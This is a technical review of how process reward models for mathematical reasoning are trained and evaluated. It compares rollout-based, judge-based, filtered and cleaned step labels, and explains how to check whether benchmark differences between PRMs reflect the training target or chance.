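The best threshold probably depends on the completer and the number of rollouts. For Qwen's completers, F1 is the same whether the threshold is one success or two, so the two kinds of mistake seem to balance there. With 64 rollouts, or a completer that is better at repairing errors, a single success would be much weaker evidence of a correct step. Even the best threshold leaves F1 about 16 points below that of the PRM trained on human labels. No threshold can separate a correct step in a hard problem from a wrong step in an easy one when both have the same rollout value.

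### Filtering with a judge

A judge model can sometimes tell those two steps apart. For consensus filtering, Zhang and colleagues labelled each solution with two methods. One used 8 rollouts per step and counted a step as correct if at least one rollout succeeded. The other used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge. They kept a solution only if both methods placed the first error at the same step or neither found an error.

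| Training labels | Samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, hard | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Filtered, hard | about 350,000 | 46.3 | 65.7 |
| Rollouts, hard | 3 million | 40.2 | 65.4 |
| Rollouts, soft | 3 million | 40.2 | 65.4 |
| Filtered, hard | 1.5 million | 66.5 | 67.2 |
| Filtered, soft | 1.5 million | 49.3 | 65.4 |

*Effect of consensus filtering. For soft labels on 3 million samples, the same paper also gives a best-of-8 score of 64.4.*

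In the smaller experiment, training on the filtered labels raised F1 by 6 points over the rollout labels but only matched training on the judge's labels for the full set. Best-of-8 results hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a gain in data efficiency, since the PRM trained on filtered data needed only 40% of the samples. That saves training time but not labelling effort, because both methods still had to label all 860,000 solutions. Someone who already had the judge's labels would have little reason to add the rollouts.

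The result was very different in the larger experiment, where filtering halved the data and raised F1 from 40.2 to 66.5. Increasing the unfiltered data from 860,000 to 3 million samples made no difference, but roughly quadrupling the filtered data added 20 points, so extra data apparently helps more when the labels are cleaner.

The agreement between the two methods may not explain all of this, because Zhang and colleagues trained no PRM on the judge's labels alone for the larger set. At 860,000 samples, the judge's labels worked just as well without the rollouts, and they might have done so again at 3 million.

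### What the rollouts add to the judge

There is still reason to expect the rollouts to help, because their labels depend on the correct answer, which the judge's prompt doesn't include. When a solution's final answer is wrong, its last step gets a negative label, so the rollout labels always mark at least one error. The filter drops any such solution in which the judge finds no error, which is useful because this judge's main weakness is missing errors.

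Agreement on the position also makes it more likely that the position is right. Suppose 100 solutions have eight steps each, one first error and a wrong final answer. The judge names the right step in 40, a wrong step in 20 and no error in the other 40. The rollouts name the right step in 30 and a wrong step in 70. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the other seven steps, then

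$$100 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 = 12$$

solutions survive with the right position, and

$$100 \times 0.2 \times 0.7 \times \tfrac{1}{7} = 2$$

survive with a wrong one. The filter keeps only 14 of the 100 solutions, but 86% of their labels are right, compared with 40% for the judge alone and 30% for the rollouts alone.

Real mistakes are less independent than this. If a solution reaches the right answer despite a wrong step, the completer may well succeed from that step too, and a judge that misses the mistake will also label the step correct. The filter then keeps the solution as an example of sound reasoning. It also removes correct solutions that contain a step from which the completer never succeeds, so the PRM is trained on fewer sound steps that the completer can't finish from.

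The best evidence that filtering adds something is that the resulting PRMs outperform the judge. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has an F1 of 61.2 on ProcessBench when prompted directly, while the PRM trained on 1.5 million filtered samples reaches 66.5 with a tenth of the parameters. The filter could explain this gain if it removed many of the judge's missed errors. But a large training set can also average out some of a judge's random mistakes, so the comparison doesn't prove that filtering helped.

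A filter without rollouts could test how much of the benefit comes from the answer key. It would keep a solution if the judge finds an error and the answer is wrong, or finds none and the answer is right. It would still keep solutions where the judge misplaces the error. Comparing the two filters would show what the rollouts contribute beyond checking the answer.

### Hard and soft labels

In every solution that survives filtering, the hard labels match the judge's verdict on each step up to the first error, so they are effectively correctness labels rather than rollout-value labels. The rollouts help determine which solutions are kept, but a PRM trained on those solutions learns correctness as assessed by the judge.

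The soft labels still estimate rollout value. If the judge accepts a valid step and 2 of 8 rollouts from it succeed, its hard label is 1 and its soft label is 0.25. At the first error, no rollout succeeds, so both labels are 0, and Zhang and colleagues delete the steps after it. The two versions of the filtered data therefore differ only in the labels of steps that both methods accept.

After filtering, hard labels gave an F1 of 66.5 and soft labels 49.3, whereas before filtering both gave 40.2. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise had hidden the difference, which they attribute to the low soft labels that some correct steps receive. The loss function may also contribute, since they used cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for soft ones. Training both versions with cross-entropy would show how much.

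Google's OmegaPRM team had reached the opposite conclusion in 2024. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, PRMs trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. A third version, at 64.2%, learned from pairs of alternative next steps. If the two steps have rollout values $p$ and $q$, the training target for preferring the first is

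$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1+p-q).$$

For values of 0.875 and 0.25, the pairwise target is 0.81. It depends only on the difference between the two values, so it does not reflect how hard the problem is, much as progress does not.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Luo and colleagues did not use a judge to filter their labels, and Zhang and colleagues found no difference in F1 between hard and soft labels on unfiltered data. Hard labels did better only after a judge had removed the solutions where those labels were misleading.

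That still leaves soft labels with a 7-point advantage in Google's results and none in Qwen's. The difficulty of the problems may explain part of this difference. Luo and colleagues used MATH and left out the easiest and hardest training questions. On a problem of moderate difficulty, a completer might recover from a wrong step 20% of the time. At least one of 8 rollouts then succeeds 83% of the time, so the hard label is usually wrong, while a soft label near 0.2 correctly suggests an error. On an olympiad problem, a correct step might also have a value of 0.2, and the soft label would be misleading. Difficulty can't explain the whole difference, though, because hard and soft labels also tie on ProcessBench's MATH subset, at 45.8 and 46.0.

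Luo and colleagues also used a different kind of test, measuring accuracy on individual steps instead of the position of the first error. Their test set was small and built from MATH test problems, and they don't explain how they labelled it. If the labels came from rollouts, a PRM trained to predict rollout value would have had an advantage. Their result is therefore weak evidence about correctness, but it is still a reason to try soft labels when no judge is available.

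### The released Qwen PRMs

The two PRMs that Qwen released in January 2025 were trained on consensus-filtered data with hard labels. Zhang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, replaced the part that predicts the next word with a small network that outputs one number, and trained it on the last token of each step.

Their ProcessBench F1 scores (73.5 and 78.3) and best-of-8 scores (67.6% and 69.3%) are the highest of any PRMs in Qwen's comparisons. The smaller PRM beats majority voting on all seven benchmarks, and none of the PRMs trained on a single source of labels did that. Its F1 is also 7 points higher than the filtered PRM's in the experiment above, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain the gap.

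The advantage shrinks when a stronger policy generates the solutions. With Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct as the policy, majority voting gets 70.2%, the smaller PRM 69.9% and the larger one 70.7%. Qwen's ORM, which is the same size as the larger PRM, gets 70.8%. Even a PRM that is good at finding errors can improve little on majority voting when the policy makes few errors and the vote is usually right.

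More samples don't clearly help either. With 64 solutions per problem from the smaller policy, the 72-billion-parameter PRM averages 59.2% over six benchmarks, compared with 60.5% for the ORM. The ORM's lead comes entirely from the 2024 AIME, where it solves 11 of the 30 problems and the PRM solves 7. On the other five benchmarks, the PRM is about one point ahead.

### Cleaning rollout labels without a judge

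Running a judge model with 72 billion parameters on millions of solutions takes a lot of compute, and a PRM trained on its output partly copies the judge's abilities. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how well rollout labels can work without a judge.

They first compared rollout labels with the human labels in ProcessBench, using four small completers and 8 rollouts per step. They also measured the completer's self-confidence on each problem, defined as its success rate when given only the question. When the completer rarely solved a problem, the rollout labels tended to place the error too early, because the completer failed even after correct steps. When a stronger completer usually solved the problem, the labels tended to place the error too late, because the completer corrected the first mistake and failed only after further mistakes. Most late placements were off by only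 a few steps.

SCAN's labelling procedure follows from these patterns:

1. A model samples 64 or 128 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH training problems. The share with the right answer gives its self-confidence.
2. On problems with high self-confidence, solutions with the right answer count as correct throughout, without any further rollouts.
3. Solutions to those problems with a wrong answer get 8 rollouts per step, from the first step until one has no successes.
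4. That step and the two before it get a rescaled soft label. All earlier steps get 1.

The rescaled label is the success rate after the step divided by the self-confidence, with a maximum of 1:

$$\min\left(\frac{Q_t}{Q_0},\,1\right).$$

Dividing by $Q_0$ removes some of the effect of problem difficulty. A step that leaves the completer's chance of success the same as at the start gets a 1, whether that chance was 50% or 90%.

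Take an invented solution to a problem with a self-confidence of 0.8. The real error is in step 5, but the completer still recovers from it twice in 8 attempts:

| Step | Successful rollouts | Hard label | Soft label | SCAN label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/8 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 2 | 8/8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 6/8 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 5/8 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 5, the error | 2/8 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
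| 6 | 0/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*The hard labels place the error one step late. SCAN's labels express doubt about the steps just before the first complete failure.*

The number of steps with soft labels determines where the method falls between ordinary hard and soft labelling. With no soft labels before the failing step, it would use hard labels, and with soft labels everywhere it would be close to soft labelling. Ding and colleagues found that two steps worked better than either extreme. But they chose that number partly by its results on ProcessBench and had studied the noise on the same benchmark, so their ProcessBench scores are probably somewhat too high.

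They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on two datasets. A 1.5-billion-parameter model produced all 101,000 samples in SCAN-Base. SCAN-Pro adds about 97,000 more from two larger models.

| PRM | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-Base | 73.8 | 61.7 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 56.8 | 69.1 |
| SCAN-Pro | 80.9 | 65.3 | 45.9 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 70.1 |
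| Human labels, PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 69.3 |
| Qwen's released 7B PRM | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 | 70.1 |

*ProcessBench F1 scores and mean best-of-8 accuracy over four benchmarks with the minimum rule. Majority voting gets 68.7.*

These are strong results for labels from small completers. Ding and colleagues report that the 1.5-billion-parameter approach uses 6% of the inference compute of ordinary rollout labelling, and both datasets together took about 375 GPU hours. The paper's headline improvement in F1, from 19.9 to 59.1, is less informative because the baseline is Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct prompted as a judge, not a PRM trained on ordinary rollout labels.

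SCAN-Pro's lead over the PRM trained on human labels comes mostly from GSM8K. On OlympiadBench, it locates 44.2% of the errors, against 35.7% for that PRM, but it accepts only 47.8% of the correct solutions, against 87.3%. False alarms on hard problems were the typical failure of Qwen's rollout labels, and SCAN hasn't removed them. This may be partly because its training data leaves out the problems that were hardest for the completers.

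That selection also makes the paper's figures for label noise harder to interpret. By Ding and colleagues' measure, cleaning reduced the share of noisy samples from 56.2% to 19.1% with Llama-3.1-8B as the completer and from 51.8% to 29.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some of this drop must come from keeping easier problems, where rollouts were already more reliable. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't catch wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer, because it treats all such solutions as correct.

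Cleaner rollout labels also help when they are combined with a judge's labels. Ding and colleagues combined each version of their rollout labels with judgements from QwQ-32B, a stronger judge than Qwen used, on 100,000 samples. Replacing ordinary rollout labels with SCAN's raised F1 from 52.5 to 60.8 and best-of-8 from 69.0% to 70.3%. Like Qwen's experiment, theirs did not include a run with the judge's labels alone.

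### Discounting repaired mistakes

When a completer repairs a wrong step, it often writes that an earlier result was wrong and redoes it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, from January 2026, uses these written corrections to fix the labels. A small judge model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, checks whether each successful rollout revises or rejects the step under test. A rollout that does so counts as a failure for that step.

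In the counting problem, two rollouts succeeded after the error in step 3. One redid the addition, so the judge would discount it. The other abandoned the count and worked from the last digits. Because it never corrected step 3, it still counts as a success, and the step keeps its hard label of 1. The method catches rollouts that explicitly repair an error, but not those that avoid it by taking a different approach.

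The researchers compared the labels with human labels from PRM800K. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the completer they used for training, agreement rose from 66.5% to 69.3% of steps. With the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 61.0% to 68.2%. Agreement rose with every completer tested, but nearly a third of the labels still differed from the human ones.

The second part of the method uses the PRM's own scores to revise its training labels. After a first round of training, the PRM scores every step. Where its score differs from the label by more than a set margin, the score replaces the label, and training starts again. The margin shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1 over three rounds. For example, suppose a valid step is labeled 0 because all 8 rollouts happened to fail. If the PRM has learned from similar steps to score it at 0.9, its new label is 0.9.

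This should work well for random mistakes, which a model trained on many examples tends to average out, but it is less suited to systematic ones. If the completer fails after nearly every correct step in a certain kind of problem, the PRM learns to score those steps low, and its scores then agree with the bad labels.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 128,000 solutions, with about a million steps, at each stage of the method:

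| Training labels | Errors located, OlympiadBench | Correct solutions passed, OlympiadBench | Average F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hard labels | 12.6 | 60.1 | 30.4 | 71.5 |
| Repaired mistakes discounted | 22.5 | 61.2 | 44.3 | 74.7 |
| Labels also revised by the PRM | 35.8 | 60.5 | 57.4 | 75.9 |

*The first three columns of figures come from ProcessBench. Best-of-8 is the mean over four benchmarks, with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the policy and the average step score as the rule.*

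F1 rises by 27 points overall, the largest gain so far from cleaning rollout labels with a judge this small. Each part's contribution is less certain, because the middle F1 is given as 44.3 but the accuracies listed for that PRM imply about 47. The gain is also large partly because the starting F1 of 30.4 is low, about 10 points below that of Qwen's PRM trained on ordinary rollout labels.

On OlympiadBench, all of the improvement comes from locating more errors, while the share of correct solutions that pass stays at about 60%. This is surprising, because the researchers introduced label revision mainly to fix the labels of correct steps that rollouts had marked as wrong. On Omni-MATH, the share rises from 54.6% to 61.9%, but false alarms on hard problems remain common, as with SCAN.

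The paper reports gains of 3.2 to 5.6% in best-of-N. With the 14-billion-parameter policy, the full method scores 4.4 points higher than ordinary hard labels, but this only equals majority voting, at 75.8%. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, it gains 5 points but still scores below voting, 65.4% against 66.3%. The better labels are useful because they improve a PRM that was worse than using no PRM, but they don't make it better than majority voting.

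### Labelling steps by relative progress

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, turn to progress instead. They had noticed that many steps with at least one successful rollout were wrong, so they label a step by how much of the previous rollout value it preserves:

$$\text{label}_t = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad \frac{Q_t}{Q_{t-1}} \ge 0.8, \quad\text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

In the counting problem, the value was 0.5 before step 1 and 0.5, 0.875 and 0.25 after steps 1, 2 and 3. The ratios are 1, 1.75 and 0.29, so the labels are 1, 1 and 0, which match the correctness labels. Ordinary hard labels missed the error in step 3. The ratio also works on a hard problem with a starting value of 0.125. A harmless first step leaves the value unchanged, so the ratio is 1 and the step is correctly labeled 1.

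Zhao and colleagues found that requiring a ratio of at least 1, so that a correct step never lowers the chance of success, worked poorly. Sampling error is a likely reason. If a harmless step leaves the true value at 0.5 and each estimate comes from 64 rollouts, the estimate after the step is lower than the one before it 47% of the time. With a threshold of 0.8, the step gets a negative label only about 11% of the time. With the same threshold but only 8 rollouts per estimate, that rises to 31%, so this method needs far more rollouts than ordinary hard labels do. Zhao and colleagues use 32 per step on easy problems, 64 on most and 128 on the hardest.

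Because of this tolerance, five steps in a row can each lower the value by 20% and still count as correct, although together they cut it to a third. An error that the completer repairs easily also gets a 1, and a valid but unhelpful step can get a 0. Zhao and colleagues add a judge, which could catch many of these cases. The judge, QwQ-32B, analyses each step in words, writes a short Python program to check it and uses the output to label the step. If any of its labels for a solution differs from the relative-progress label, they discard the whole solution. This removes about 51% of the candidates and leaves 23,000 examples, all based on MATH training problems.

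Every label kept after filtering agrees with the judge, as with Qwen's filtered hard labels, so the PRM's target is closer to correctness than to progress. Relative progress is used mainly to decide which of the judge's labels to keep.

Unlike the other PRMs here, GenPRM writes an analysis and a program for each step and runs the program before giving a verdict. Its score is the probability of the word "Yes". It can repeat this several times and average the scores. With repeated checks, the 7-billion-parameter version outperforms Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM on ProcessBench, and a 1.5-billion-parameter version outperforms GPT-4o.

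We can conclude little from those results about relative progress as a label, because the written analysis may account for most of GenPRM's performance. Zhao and colleagues trained another 7-billion-parameter PRM on the same data to answer "Yes" or "No" directly, and GenPRM clearly beat it. GenPRM also learned to write its analyses from examples by QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, and its base model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

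## Checking that a difference comes from the target

Many published comparisons, like GenPRM's, change more than the label. Two PRMs may differ in their training solutions, base model, loss or scoring rule as well as their target, and a gap of a point or two may be chance. Readers can check for much of this in a paper's tables and appendices.

### What else changed

The training data is the first thing to check. Zhang and colleagues used one base model for all four label sets in their main comparison, but only two of the sets share their solutions:

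| Labels | Problems | Who wrote the solutions | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd | GSM8K and MATH | 7B and 13B models trained on those problems | 440,000 |
| Rollouts, Qwen | Qwen's own collection | Qwen mathematics models, 7B and 72B | 860,000 |
| Judge model | Qwen's own collection | Qwen mathematics models, 7B and 72B | 860,000 |
| Humans, PRM800K | MATH | A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 | 264,000 |

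*What varies along with the label source in Qwen's comparison.*

Changing the data raised the ProcessBench F1 nearly twice as much as changing the target. Replacing the Math-Shepherd data with Qwen's, while keeping rollout labels, raised it by 11.2 points, compared with 6.4 points for replacing rollout labels with judge labels on the same solutions.

Even the matched pair may differ in the number of labelled steps used for training, because training uses no steps after the first negative label and the two methods often put that label in different places. On hard problems, where rollouts tend to fail early, the rollout-trained PRM probably learns from fewer steps per solution. Reporting the number of labelled steps as well as the number of solutions can reveal this difference.

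The base model matters too. The PRMs in this table all learned from hard rollout labels:

| Training solutions | Base model | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.8 |
| Math-Shepherd | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 27.8 and 28.9 |
| Qwen, 860,000 samples | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 40.1 |
| Qwen, 3 million samples | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 40.2 |

*ProcessBench results for one kind of label. The 21.8 and 27.8 come from Jia and colleagues, the rest from Zhang and colleagues.*

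The 18-point range is wider than the gap between human labels and Qwen's rollout labels. The second row is reassuring, though, because two teams that used the same data and base model got results within about a point of each other.

Results reported for the same method may also come from different data. Ding and colleagues got F1 scores of 56.8 and 59.1 with SCAN's cleaned labels. When Jia and colleagues reimplemented SCAN with the same base model and labelling rule, they got 29.1, about half as much. They had applied the cleaning to the Math-Shepherd solutions, with an older completer based on Llemma-7B, whereas Ding and colleagues used newer solutions and mostly Qwen completers.

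### How large a difference chance can produce

In Qwen's best-of-8 test, the PRM trained on rollout labels beat the one trained on human labels by an average of one point. About two thirds of that lead comes from Minerva Math, where the PRMs picked correct answers to 114 and 101 of the 272 problems respectively, a gap of 4.8 points. Each score has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.4\times 0.6/272}\approx 0.030$, or 3 points. If the PRMs had been tested on separate sets of problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.2 points, and a gap of 4.8 points could easily arise by chance.

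But both PRMs chose from the same eight solutions to the same problems. They often pick solutions with the same answer, and those problems provide no evidence about which PRM is better. A paired test uses only the problems where one PRM is right and the other wrong. If $b$ is the number that only the rollout-trained PRM gets right and $c$ the number that only the other gets right, the difference in standard errors is roughly

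$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

We know that $b-c=13$, but the paper doesn't report $b$ and $c$ separately. At least one of the eight solutions is right on 134 problems (the upper bound), and the rollout-trained PRM solves 114 of these, so $c$ can be at most 20.

| Only the rollout-trained PRM is right | Only the human-label PRM is right | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0 | 3.6 |
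| 23 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 33 | 20 | 1.8 |

*Three cases compatible with the published Minerva Math scores.*

The published percentages therefore don't show whether the evidence is strong or weak, and only the results for individual problems could show that. Minerva Math also stands out because it has the largest gap of the seven benchmarks. If the PRMs were equally good and the benchmarks independent, at least one of the seven would show a gap of 1.8 standard errors or more about 40% of the time.

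Detecting a small difference between two PRMs takes many problems. If they disagree on 10% of problems, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about $\sqrt{0.10/n}$, where $n$ is the number of problems. This is 1.4 points on the 500 problems of MATH500. A one-point difference would need about 4,000 problems to reach two standard errors.

The paired test doesn't cover variation in training, where a different random seed would give a slightly different PRM. An experiment by Jia and colleagues gives a rough idea of the effect on ProcessBench. They trained five PRMs, replacing 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the correct training solutions with flawed ones still labeled "correct". The average F1 scores were 64.3, 62.4, 62.4, 62.8 and 62.0, although more bad labels should lower the scores steadily. On GSM8K, F1 rose from 72.8 to 76.4 when the share of flawed solutions went from 5%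 to 10%. A difference of two or three points on one subset can easily come from retraining.

This issue is especially severe in small experiments. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares step rewards with outcome rewards for a model with half a billion parameters and finds a gap of about 10 points. That gap is four or five problems on a 45-problem test, and it comes from one training run for each kind of reward. The paper describes the gap as indicative rather than statistically confirmed.

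### More samples and stronger policies

A ranking from one policy and one number of samples may not hold for others. Zhang and colleagues tested two of their PRMs, one trained on the Math-Shepherd data and the other on human labels, in three settings:

| Policy | Samples per problem | Math-Shepherd labels | Human labels | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 8 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 66.2 |
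| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 64 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 8 | 69.5 | 69.4 | 70.2 |

*Mean accuracy with the product rule. The 64-sample test uses a different set of benchmarks.*

The lead of human labels shrinks from 0.6 points to 0.3 with 64 samples, and with the stronger policy human labels trail by 0.1. These differences are too small to rank the two kinds of label, and both PRMs score below majority voting every time.

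The scores with 64 samples are lower because that test includes the 2024 AIME and other hard problems. On the three benchmarks that appear in both tests with the smaller policy, the human labels lead by 0.8 points with both 8 and 64 samples. However, something besides the sample count may have changed, because the majority-voting score on Minerva Math fell from 41.2% to 34.6%, and extra votes alone are unlikely to cause that drop.

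The one-point lead for rollout labels comes from a single policy with eight samples. The PRM that achieved it, trained on Qwen's own rollouts, is missing from the published results for 64 samples and for the larger policy.

The number of samples matters because best-of-N picks the solution with the highest score, and more samples make it more likely that one is a wrong solution the PRM overrates. Jia and colleagues saw this with ImplicitPRM on MATH500 solutions written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. ImplicitPRM was the best of six methods with 8 samples, at 70.4%, but with 64 samples it fell to 69.2% and three of the other methods beat it.

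PRMs help less when the policy is stronger. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the policy to test three released PRMs trained on rollouts. They averaged 71.9%, 74.0% and 74.2%, compared with 75.8% for majority voting. The lowest was worse than taking the policy's single most probable solution, which gets 72.7%. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) likewise found that existing PRMs didn't improve the results of strong reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, and often did worse than majority voting. If every PRM in a comparison does worse than majority voting, their ranking gives little reason to use any of them for picking answers.

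### A comparison from a second group

Jia and colleagues tested six training methods on both error detection and answer selection, so their work comes closest to an independent check of Qwen's results. Their own method, learnable credit assignment (LCA), is meant to predict whether each step is correct, but it learns only from whether each final answer is right.

For every prefix, the model outputs $p_t$, the probability that the prefix contains an error. LCA combines these into one error probability for the whole solution:

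$$\hat p=\sum_t w_t p_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

Prefixes that look more likely to contain an error get more weight. Suppose a four-step solution has prefix scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. With $\alpha=1$ the combined probability is 0.65, and with $\alpha=0.2$ it is 0.89, close to the maximum of 0.9. Training compares the combined probability with the answer check, so the model has to learn which steps are wrong without step labels.

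Taking the maximum directly would match the idea that one error spoils a solution. When the researchers tried this, the PRM soon gave scores near zero to every prefix except the last. The last prefix contains the whole solution, so the PRM could predict the outcome from that prefix alone, which in effect made it an ORM.

| Method | Training signal | Cutoff | Rule | F1, 3B base | F1, 7B base | Best-of-N |
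|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCA | Final answers | Default | Product | 37.6 | 40.2 | 55.2 |
| PQM | Rollouts, ranking loss | Tuned | Minimum | 30.2 | 38.1 | 52.0 |
| ImplicitPRM | Final answers | Tuned | Minimum | 30.9 | 32.5 | 49.6 |
| OmegaPRM | Rollouts, soft labels | Tuned | Minimum | 25.3 | 30.8 | 46.1 |
| SCAN | Rollouts, cleaned | Default | Product | 25.9 | 29.1 | 54.2 |
| Math-Shepherd | Rollouts, hard labels | Default | Product | 21.8 | 27.8 | 53.8 |

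*Results from Jia and colleagues. Best-of-N is the mean accuracy on MATH500 over three policies and 8, 32 and 64 samples, with the 7B base. Majority voting gets 50.2.*

LCA and Math-Shepherd are the fairest pair to compare because they share their training solutions, base model, type of output and aggregation rule. LCA's F1 is 12.4 points higher with the larger base model and 15.8 points higher with the smaller one. LCA also picks more right answers in all nine combinations of policy and sample count, by 0.4 to 2.4 points. This last result is the opposite of Qwen's comparison, where rollout labels were better at picking answers under the same aggregation rule.

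LCA's lead in F1 may not come entirely from its target. The Math-Shepherd PRM used the default cutoff, which was far too lenient. On OlympiadBench it passed 93.8% of the correct solutions but located only 6.8% of the errors. PQM used the same rollout labels with a loss that ranks steps and a cutoff chosen for its F1 on ProcessBench's MATH subset, and it scored 10.3 points higher than the Math-Shepherd PRM. LCA leads PQM by only 2.1 points with the 7B base and trails it on the two hardest subsets. The researchers also chose LCA's $\alpha$ by its F1 on the MATH subset but tuned nothing on the benchmark for the Math-Shepherd PRM.

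Leaving LCA aside, the table seems to show the same reversal as Qwen's results. Math-Shepherd and SCAN have the lowest F1 scores with the 7B base but pick answers better than the other three methods. However, those three methods use both tuned cutoffs and the minimum rule, while Math-Shepherd and SCAN use neither. Tuning should have raised the three methods' F1 scores, and the minimum may have lowered their best-of-N results, so the scoring choices alone could produce this pattern. Scoring every PRM with the same rules would test this without new training.

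Another experiment also shows how much the training data matters. Jia and colleagues trained LCA on 30,000 solutions from PRM800K, labelling each solution by whether human labellers had found any error in it. The average F1 was 64.3, close to that of a PRM trained on the human step labels. It was 40.2 in the main comparison, which also used a different base model and $\alpha$. Right answers with flawed reasoning probably explain little of the gap, because adding 20% of such solutions lowered the score by only 2.4 points.

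### Solutions that correct themselves

Nearly all the comparisons so far use short solutions in which a mistake usually persists to the end. Reasoning models write much longer solutions and often correct their own errors.

*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) changed the labelling rule for such solutions. A judge marks a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier error, but as correct if it repairs the error or starts a sound new approach. In the counting problem, a policy might find 500 multiples of 2 or 5, recheck the sum and correct it to 600. The correction gets a label of 0 under the first-error convention and 1 under the new rule.

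They also compared judge labels with hard rollout labels on the same solutions, which had about a million steps in total. The rollouts took 23,040 GPU hours, or about 80 seconds of GPU time per step.

| Policy | Samples per problem | Rollout labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 8 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 64 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 8 | 38.6 | 46.6 |
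| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 64 | 43.6 | 51.8 |

*Accuracy on MATH500 when PRMs choose among long solutions.*

Judge labels also do better with 16 and 32 samples, even though the test uses the last step's score, the rule that should suit rollout labels best. However, the judge behind these labels was much stronger than Qwen's. The published example of the labels comes from OpenAI's o1, which was right on 96.3% of steps in a manual check, while the completer was a 7-billion-parameter model. The result therefore supports labels from a strong judge over labels from a small completer, but it doesn't show that correctness is a better target than rollout value in general.

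The new rule for corrected mistakes may not have caused the improvement. When Yang and colleagues instead cut solutions off at the first error and added more solutions to keep the number of labelled steps equal, accuracy on MATH500 with 64 samples was 79.2%, the same as with the new rule. The new rule did better on the 2024 AIME by only two of 30 problems.

Rollout labels seem less reliable on long solutions. Two completers agreed on only 79% of step labels, and agreement fell as solutions got longer. But the same paper shows that the ranking of training datasets can reverse with a different base model. Of two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, the one trained on the Math-Shepherd data picked the right answer on 75.8% of MATH500 problems, against 71.2% for the one trained on PRM800K. With a 14-billion-parameter base model, PRM800K led by 81.0% to 77.0%.

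Released PRMs lose very different amounts of accuracy on solutions with corrected mistakes. Yang and colleagues collected solutions with right answers and measured how often each PRM accepted them. When the solutions contained a mistake that the policy later corrected, acceptance fell from 98% to 88% for Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM and from 79% to 27% for the original Math-Shepherd PRM. In theory a rollout value should recover once the policy fixes the mistake, so the target doesn't explain why the Math-Shepherd PRM did so badly, but its training on short solutions might. Every solution in the test had a right answer, so a PRM that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

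The way a test treats repaired mistakes can decide which PRM looks better. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined the ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but contain a wrong step. They treat these solutions as recoveries and count it as a mistake when a PRM rejects one, whereas Zhang and colleagues count it as a success when a PRM flags one. By Lee, Lee and colleagues' measure, PRMs did worse than ORMs, and larger PRMs did worse than smaller ones, though the larger ones may only have been better at noticing errors. In some of the solutions, the errors may also have cancelled out rather than been repaired.

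Longer solutions also give a PRM more chances to raise a false alarm. If each step has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a sound 10-step solution has an 18% chance of getting at least one, and a sound 50-step solution has a 64% chance. Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a PRM's error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's stays bounded. This is another reason to include an ORM when testing on long solutions.

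### Subjects other than mathematics

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the advantage of step labels over outcome labels extends beyond mathematics. They trained PRMs and ORMs on the same base models. Each type had two versions, one that outputs a score directly and one that writes an analysis first. In mathematics, with human labels from PRM800K, the direct PRM picked answers better than the direct ORM. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects, the two performed about equally. The ORM that writes an analysis did best overall, and the PRM that writes one did worst.

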